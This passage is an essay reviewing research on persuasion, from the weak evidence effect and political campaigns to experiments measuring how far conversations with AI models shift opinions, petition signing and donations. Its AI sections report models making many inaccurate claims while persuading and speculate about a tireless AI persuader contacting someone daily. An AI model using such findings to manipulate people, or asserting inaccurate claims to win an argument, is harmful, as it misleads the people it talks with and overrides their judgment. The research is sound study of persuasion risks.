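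Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. In their Stick Contest, five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

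The 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. Two-thirds expected the contestants to show their most extreme stick. Participants then acted as the judge. Some saw the "longer" contestant show a 6-inch stick, just above the midpoint, and others saw the "shorter" contestant show a 4-inch stick, just below it. On a scale where 50 is neutral, belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 among those who expected the strongest evidence, so the weak stick lowered their belief in the side it was meant to support. Among those who expected something less extreme, the average was 50.1, so the stick had no effect either way.

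The first group still adjusted too little, given their own assumption. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, a 6-inch stick means none of the five is longer than 6 inches. Assuming all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, the average would then exceed 5 inches only about 3% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues measured what people expected but didn't try to change it. The people who expected the strongest stick may also have been more attentive or more motivated, although the researchers screened out inattentive participants and asked the rest to explain their answers. Judging by those explanations, people who expected a moderate stick often had a thoughtful reason, such as that a contestant who worries about looking biased may avoid the most extreme evidence.

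The weak evidence effect is a limited obstacle for a persuader with many true facts to choose from. Listeners who expect the best evidence will hold a weak fact against the persuader, but one who can predict their reactions well could choose a stronger fact or avoid the subject. The effect is a more serious obstacle when the persuader has few strong facts. A contestant whose longest stick is 6 inches has nothing better to show, and a suspicious judge will hold that against him.

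Such suspicion can also slow learning. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, simulated listeners hearing selected truths, such as a pharmaceutical-funded investigator's report that some patients improved, which omits that most did not. Credulous listeners learned quickly from helpful speakers, but speakers who only wanted to persuade easily misled them. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, got closer to the truth even with persuasive speakers, but took longer to get there. A person who deals mostly with honest speakers would therefore learn more slowly by treating everyone like a contestant in the Stick Contest.

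### Weighing an adviser's motives

People seem to be suspicious only of speakers who have a reason to mislead them. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (Oktar et al., 2025) asked 626 Americans to imagine receiving advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how good the card was likely to be for each of the 16 combinations.

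People thought less of a card when the adviser recommending it earned a larger bonus. The bonus gave them another explanation for the advice, so the advice was weaker evidence that the card was good. This effect was smaller when they expected the adviser to care about them. In a second experiment, with 555 people, Oktar and colleagues found that an incentive increased trust when the adviser and the listener shared the payoff. If people simply distrusted anyone who stood to gain, the incentive would have reduced trust.

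Oktar and colleagues compared these judgements with a mathematical model of a listener who reasons correctly about the adviser's incentives and benevolence. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.94 and 0.99 in all three stories. The model had three adjustable settings. A high correlation also means mainly that people ranked the situations as the model did. It can't show that they trusted each adviser by the right amount, because there is no real credit card whose quality could be checked. Participants also read the exact size of each bonus, one after another, which made the adviser's motive very hard to overlook.

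In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, people had to judge how real partners were likely to behave. Two players took turns at the same questions, and after making a first attempt, the second player saw a number from the first player. This number was either advice or the first player's own answer, which the second player was allowed to spy on. Competition encouraged dishonest advice and made the second player rely less on the number. But the difference between advice and spying was small, with people moving 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had spied on, according to *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The first player could lie when giving advice, which gave the second player more reason for caution than selection alone would.

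How much listeners correct for selected evidence therefore seems to depend on the cues they get. When Oktar and colleagues raised the adviser's bonus, trust fell, and when Enke reminded people about the hidden numbers, their errors halved. The silence game is an exception, because listeners knew what the sender wanted and knew a number was hidden, yet they still guessed close to the average. Knowing about the motive and the hidden evidence is apparently not enough if nothing prompts listeners to use that knowledge. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, also report limits in how people reason about deliberately misleading evidence, using a game in which players guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues.

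Outside the laboratory, listeners usually know less. Farina and colleagues told their players the size of the pool so that any mistakes would come from how people reasoned, not from wrong guesses about its size. Someone asking an adviser about a medicine seldom knows how many relevant studies the adviser has left out, or whether the adviser wants her to take the medicine. Unlike the players, she can ask follow-up questions or look for the missing studies, but only if she suspects that something is missing.

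### How people react to paltering

Paltering is harder to notice than silence because the listener hears what sounds like an answer. She infers the false part herself because she assumes that the speaker is being cooperative. *Misleading Health Consumers Through Violations of Communicative Norms* argues that the American Diabetes Association's "Diabetes Myths" web page could mislead readers in a similar way, because calling a claim a myth implies that it is clearly false, and the association used the word for claims that were not clearly false.

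In negotiation experiments published in 2017, Rogers and colleagues studied what happens when people discover that the other side has paltered, or misled them with true statements. Palterers tended to defend themselves by pointing out that their statements were true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression and thought it especially unethical to palter in reply to a direct question. Palterers were likely to get more out of a deal than honest negotiators, but they also ran a greater risk of reaching no agreement and of damaging their reputations.

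A direct question is useful even if it doesn't produce a straight answer, because a misleading answer will harm the speaker more if the truth comes out. The negotiator who boasts of ten years of growth takes that risk, since the buyer will see next year's flat sales. A persuader who leaves out facts that the listener never comes across may face no such harm.

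## What campaigns, advertising and propaganda have achieved

Laboratory games last minutes and involve small sums, but political campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and hire professionals to do it. A typical American congressional campaign spends almost half its budget on television advertisements. People who expect persuasion to have a low limit often cite political campaigns, because researchers have repeatedly found that campaigns change very few votes.

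### Letters, calls and visits

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own. Most were field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the campaign did not contact. In general elections, contact during the last two months won about one vote for every 800 people reached. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence was one in 175.

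Voters ignore much of what comes through the letterbox, so the new studies focused on doorstep conversations. The canvassing organisation Working America first invited voters to take an online survey on many subjects, which made it harder to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then asked some of these voters which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it, while other voters heard a placebo message. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about two points.

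The same organisation could persuade people in other circumstances. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points when measured a week later. On ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, contact from campaigns moved the vote by 3.2 points on average. Neither kind of contest puts party labels beside the choices. In a general election, most voters already agree with their own party on the issues they care about, so not many facts would make them desert it.

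Timing also mattered. Kalla and Broockman found four general-election studies that measured the effects of early contact twice, and three of them also tested contact close to the election.

| Contest and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislatures, mail | 3.0 points | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 points | −0.2 | 1.2 |
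| Ohio senator, visits | 5.9 points | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislator, visits | 5.8 points | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman think that late contact fails because voters have by then learned from news coverage most of what a campaign could tell them. If so, the failures show that people don't respond to information they already have, which is different from seeing through a persuader.

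### Advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran the same experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential race. Each week they showed members of a representative sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance. The largest favourable effect in any week was 0.43 points on the rating scale, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, which corrects a higher figure in the article.

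Many theories of persuasion predict that messages with a small average effect have large effects in the right setting. Coppock and colleagues compared attack messages with positive ones, swing states with safe ones, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. The effects were similarly small across all these comparisons.

Hewitt and colleagues analysed experiments that campaigns ran, which show how much a persuader could gain by picking the best advertisement. The first two columns of figures below are the study's estimates of the immediate effect on vote choice. The last two are calculated on the assumption that the effects follow a bell curve and that the persuader can forecast them perfectly.

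| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation | Best of ten | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

By this calculation, even someone who could perfectly predict which of a million presidential advertisements would work best would move the average viewer by little more than two points. A persuader limited to short videos like those that campaigns already make can therefore move an average audience only slightly, though one with better material or more time could have a larger effect.

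Viewers may also respond less to presidential advertisements because they already know the candidates. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. Messages were more persuasive when they were about the candidate people knew less about, and when they contained more information. Some of these messages led people to abandon their party's candidate, so party loyalty doesn't fully explain the small effects. A persuader with true, relevant facts that the listener hasn't heard can expect to do better than a presidential campaign, though this advantage shrinks as the listener learns more about the subject.

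A single advertisement or visit is also a small part of a campaign. If each of twenty contacts won one vote in 800 and the effects added up, together they would win one vote in 40. Few experiments on a single contact are large enough to detect an effect of one vote in 800.

Some researchers have therefore tested longer exposure. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on what people knew, how they rated the candidates or whether they voted. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of online advertisements against Donald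 Trump. They found no evidence that it changed turnout on average, though the effect varied with how likely each voter was to support Trump, as estimated by a statistical model.

Despite these results, the campaigns may have spent their money well. A Cato Institute brief on the Facebook and Instagram study estimates that $1,000 of extra advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Earlier research estimated that television advertisements gained 6 votes per $1,000. Both figures are compatible with a tiny effect on each viewer, because online advertisements reach many people cheaply.

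### What the averages can hide

The common objection that campaigns look weak only because their opponents cancel them out can't explain the results of the field experiments. An opponent who doesn't know which voters received the message can't reply to them alone, so any reply reaches the comparison group too. But competition may still weaken each message, because voters who have heard both sides already know the main arguments. A listener who has heard only one side may be easier to persuade.

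A more serious objection is that an average can hide people whose views changed a lot. An advertisement that wins over 5% of its viewers and drives away 4.3% has the same average effect, a gain of 0.7 points, as one that wins over 0.7% and drives away nobody. Coppock and colleagues would have noticed if Democrats and Republicans had reacted in opposite ways, but they would have missed differences that depended on something they didn't measure, such as whether a viewer had lost a job.

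Kalla and Broockman describe a case from North Carolina in 2016, where canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting an unpopular law governing which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Support for his Democratic opponent seemed to rise among Black voters and fall among white voters. The organisation running the canvass hadn't expected this, and dropped many white voters from its list once it saw the results.

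In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights asked voters for their views, then wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them didn't realise that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters corrected this and moved the vote by about 4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 either way. The group had found a true fact that mattered to these voters and that many didn't know, which is what a superhuman predictor would look for. Four points is a large effect for a letter, but most recipients still voted as they would have anyway. Kalla and Broockman warn that results like these could be flukes, since a few of many experiments will appear to succeed by chance.

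### Propaganda on German radio

A government that controls the news can achieve much more than a campaign can. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. Historians disagree about whether to believe him, because he had good reason to exaggerate his own importance.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and poor radio reception to test whether broadcasts influenced voters. They calculated signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters. From 1929 the radio carried political news that favoured the democratic government, and the Nazis had no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the radio broadcast Nazi propaganda. If broadcasts influenced voters, their effect on the Nazi vote should have reversed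 when the content did.

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The effect on listeners was probably larger, because these figures cover the whole electorate and many Germans had no radio. But the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking opponents' meetings around the March 1933 election, and the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else changed differently in places with good reception.

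The later effects depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues used medieval massacres of Jews and votes for extreme nationalists in 1924 to identify places with a history of antisemitism. In those places, radio propaganda increased both deportations, which at that stage resulted mostly from denunciations by ordinary Germans, and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In places with a Jewish community but little history of antisemitism, the propaganda reduced both.

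This backfire could not have happened if the broadcasts had only told people that they could now attack Jews without punishment, because permission alone would not make anyone less hostile. Some listeners must have become more hostile and others less. The backfire fits the theory that people check messages against what they already believe, but the same check made propaganda more effective among people who were already prejudiced. A persuader who could address each group separately would have avoided the backfire.

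In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier sees a similar pattern in opposition to vaccines. Some people have opposed vaccination wherever it has been introduced, but their reasons have ranged from fear that smallpox inoculation would turn them into cows to fear that a measles vaccine causes autism. He concludes that such stories mostly give reasons to people who already feel uneasy. Even so, a well-chosen story might turn a parent's unease into a refusal to vaccinate their child.

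### When people have moved a long way

Kalla and Broockman cite their own experiment as evidence that better methods of persuasion may exist. In 2015, canvassers in Miami talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. They asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and let them draw the comparison with transgender people's experience themselves. A comparison group talked about recycling. Prejudice against transgender people fell by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people fell between 1998 and 2012, and the change lasted at least three months. Random assignment makes this strong evidence, but later trials of the method on other subjects generally found smaller effects, and even in Miami the average voter shifted only part of the way along the scale.

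Fraud can produce far larger changes. In a romance fraud, a stranger may exchange messages with someone every day for months, then ask for money for an emergency, and some victims send everything they have. The fraudster needs time, a victim who trusts him and wants what he seems to offer, and usually secrecy, because a friend or a bank clerk might recognise the trick.

Reports of fraud seldom include the number of people the fraudster approached. If he writes to 100,000 people and ten send him their savings, his success rate is 0.01%. In 2012 the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that some fraudsters tell implausible stories on purpose, so that sceptical people drop out before taking up their time. Fraud is therefore good evidence that persuasion can have large effects on a few responsive people, but it is weak evidence of what a persuader could do to one person chosen in advance.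 It is also weak evidence about persuasion with true statements, since romance fraudsters, for example, depend on lying about themselves.

High-control groups, which regulate their members' friendships, work and daily routine, can change a person's whole life. In the most extreme example, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died at its settlement in Guyana in 1978. But the settlement was remote and had armed guards, and about a third of the dead were children, so persuasion can't explain all the deaths.

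Recruitment is easier to measure. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, a new religious movement, in Britain in 1979. Roughly nine in ten didn't join, and no more than about one in twenty were members two years later. These people had already agreed to attend, so the rate among the general public would have been much lower. Former members can explain how a group kept them, but not how many others walked away.

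### What a tireless conversation partner would change

A persuader that talked with one person every day would also face some of these obstacles. It would have the same difficulty as a campaign on subjects where the person already knew the main facts and had settled loyalties. It also couldn't lock them in a remote settlement or make their friends pressure them. If it had to tell the truth, it couldn't invent a lover who needed money.

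Fading would protect a listener less if the persuader could contact her often. Suppose each message moves her 5 points and only a tenth of the effect is left after a week. A persuader who contacts her weekly could move her at most about 5.6 points from where she began. One who contacts her daily could move her almost 18 points, because each message arrives while most of the last one's effect remains. But every message would have to work as well as the first. That would take a supply of fresh facts, and campaigns seem to run out of them.

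A fraudster drops sceptical people because his time is scarce. A machine could keep talking to thousands of them at little cost, and could wait until one of them was lonely or short of money. But the people fraudsters give up on are probably harder to persuade, so extra persistence might persuade few of them. There is no good record of what happens when a persuader keeps trying, because human persuaders have rarely had the time.

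An adviser may differ from a campaign most in the subjects it could discuss. In an election, journalists and the other party answer a campaign's claims whether or not the voter looks for a reply. When an adviser talks with a woman about whether to leave her job or stop trusting her brother, she will hear the other side only if she asks someone else, though she may know more about her brother than the adviser does.

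## How far conversations with AI move opinions and actions

Most experiments on AI persuasion test one conversation of about ten minutes rather than months of daily advice. But they do show how much one conversation influences an average audience, and what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others.

### Ninety-one thousand conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which found little benefit from personalisation. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns.

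On average, people who talked with the AI moved 9.4 points further towards its position than a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for conversation, but its sample was smaller.

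Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener.

| Change to the persuader | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
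| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training that a company gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Across the whole study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%.

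Choosing among 12 replies is a small version of the predictor's search for the right message. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to forecast how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuader sent whichever of the 12 replies had the best forecast. This helped open models, which anyone can download and retrain, much more than commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's replies may be too similar for the choice to make much difference. All 12 replies also followed the same strategy, so a system that could switch between strategies might gain more.

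They also estimated that an AI combining the best model, training, instructions and personal information would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start 26.1 points.

### Facts did most of the work

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did the listening style that canvassers had used in Miami. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

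The AI also made more mistakes when it made more claims. Overall, 81% of its claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. One model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

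These comparisons leave some doubt about whether the facts themselves persuaded people, because a conversation full of facts may differ in other ways too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by removing one element of the conversation at a time. They asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 82. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it.

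| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasive conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the ordinary conversation. Most of the changed versions had about 130 participants each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points.

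A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. A conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. A chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. After a conversation about their theory, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side.

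These results support Mercier's view that people change their minds when they hear good reasons. They are less encouraging about source vigilance, because knowing that the AI wanted to change their minds gave participants little protection, if any. In a combined analysis with two earlier experiments, people with low trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the comparison group did.

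But the AI had an easier case to argue than someone defending a false conclusion would, because the evidence contradicts many popular conspiracy theories.

### AI against trained persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, but individual results varied widely. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message. The average is therefore weak evidence about conversations with later models.

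GPT-4 could already compete with professionals at writing single persuasive messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 4,955 Americans were shown messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, written by either GPT-4 or political consultants. On average, GPT-4's ordinary messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further than the consultants' did. But the advantage came from positions associated with the political right, and was largest, at about 6 points, for messages against vaccine mandates. There was no reliable difference on positions associated with the left. The consultants may have written weaker arguments for the right's positions.

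Later models have also done better than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment on persuading people that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. The conversation takes longer than the video, which may explain some of the difference.

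The hardest test so far pitted AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran it between October 2025 and May 2026, using ten British policy questions and text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

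| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
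| AI | An instruction to use facts | About 12.9 |

The coaching showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest individual estimate of persuasiveness for any debater, canvasser or other human persuader was still below the AI's average.

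The AI had an advantage because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, though it still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, more than twice as many as they did. This is evidence against the idea that current AI is already superhuman at predicting which facts will move a particular listener. A system that was much better at this should have kept some of its lead when it could say less. The AI seems to have won the earlier contest by saying more rather than by choosing better facts. But it was talking to strangers, so it had little information about which facts would move them.

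Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making many claims is persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. If the last explanation is right, an AI that could predict which argument matters to the listener could get the same effect with a single sentence, but prediction would help much less if every claim adds a little.

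The experiment also suggests that participants' content vigilance was weak. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

### How much of the change lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. In the 77,000-person study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debater and canvasser experiments five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

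An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The share of the effect that lasted was also at least as large for the AI as for humans, although one might expect people to forget a rapid stream of claims sooner.

Repeating the conversation could offset some of the fading, as repeating a campaign's messages could. If monthly conversations each moved someone's opinion 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remained by the next one, her opinion would never be more than about 17 points from where it began.

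### Whether the gains are flattening

The most persuasive AI in these experiments moved an average audience by roughly 10 to 16 points on a claim the researchers chose. Showing that this is a ceiling would require evidence that better systems are no more persuasive.

Larger models are more persuasive, but each further gain requires far more computing power. In the 77,000-person study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points, with no clear sign that the trend had stopped. At that rate, going from the 10.6 points they estimated for the leading models to 20 would take nearly a million times as much computation. Post-training can achieve more with much less computation, as the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows.

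Evidence is mixed on whether training for persuasion has reached its limit. In the 77,000-person study, training a model to copy successful conversations added almost nothing, while choosing among replies helped. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports almost the opposite for short texts by a small model. Training it on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations, and then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. But in that experiment, GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other studies and makes the result harder to generalise.

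AI models have improved much more slowly at persuasion than at some other abilities. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points, and the models in the debater experiments, most of them newer, moved people about 12.9. The models' actual improvement is probably smaller than this difference, because the later experiments had longer conversations and always told the AI to use facts. Over roughly the same period, from June 2024 to December 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 1% to 41%, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite.

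Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive, but their comparison between models only partly supports this. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive of the AI companies' models they tested. The instruction to use facts also didn't help every model. In the August 2025 experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

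The newest models in the studies described here include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released before the summer of 2026. AI companies have since released considerably stronger models. The slow trend so far makes a sudden jump in the average effect of a short political chat unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can remember a listener and learn from her reactions.

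Hackenburg and colleagues also note, citing Mercier and Sperber, that people may have hard psychological limits on how far others can persuade them. Like Mercier, they consider attention a more important constraint, because it is unclear how many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political conversation without being paid.

### From opinions to votes and petitions

Several experiments have measured more than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI systems argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants then said how they would vote if the election were that day.

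| Candidate | Difference in stated support between people who heard the AI argue for this candidate and for the rival |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 points |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 |

These figures compare two AIs that supported opposing candidates, so a single AI has a smaller effect. Among people who talked with the AI that supported Harris, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 points. In Canada, the AI that supported Carney raised his share by 5.0 points. The smaller American effects fit the earlier finding that campaigns struggle to persuade people about candidates they already know well.

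When the AI supporting Poilievre could not use facts and evidence, the gain in stated support for him fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same restriction made no reliable difference to stated support for Carney or either Polish candidate. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about a third of the initial shift in opinion remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

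Lin and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not how they voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

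The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A mixture of techniques, including helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first, raised signing by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on signing. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects may still be moderately related.

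They also found that the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already did. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that in the United States, the AI made its candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no reliable effect on how likely the other side's supporters were to vote. An AI can therefore get more people to act without changing what they believe, as long as it can find those who already agree.

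### Persuading people against their own interest

Getting someone to sign a petition she already supports is very different from getting her to do something that harms her. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, as quoted by a reader in the comments on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

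The best evidence against the prediction comes from the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, in which each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

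The AI clearly outperformed trained humans, and the donations cost participants real money. But giving to a children's charity isn't against someone's interest if she is glad to have helped, and nobody could lose more than £1. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, since they had to type each message from scratch and couldn't use their voice or appearance. A team with a library of ready-made answers might have narrowed the gap, because the AI's advantage in the opinion experiments came from how much it could write.

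Another experiment, included in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, came closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. People took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, so following bad advice could cost them money. In that experiment and a follow-up, whether the AI did better than paid human persuaders depended on the model and on whether it was arguing for the right answer. Its advantage also shrank over repeated interactions. However, people who believed a wrong answer still thought they were acting in their own interest, so they weren't knowingly accepting a loss.

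The prediction looks doubtful for small sums in written conversation, and nobody has properly tested it for large ones. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to give up their savings or leave their families, so evidence about such large sacrifices will mostly have to come from real cases, where it is much harder to tell what the AI contributed.

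## What happens when the persuader must keep to accurate claims

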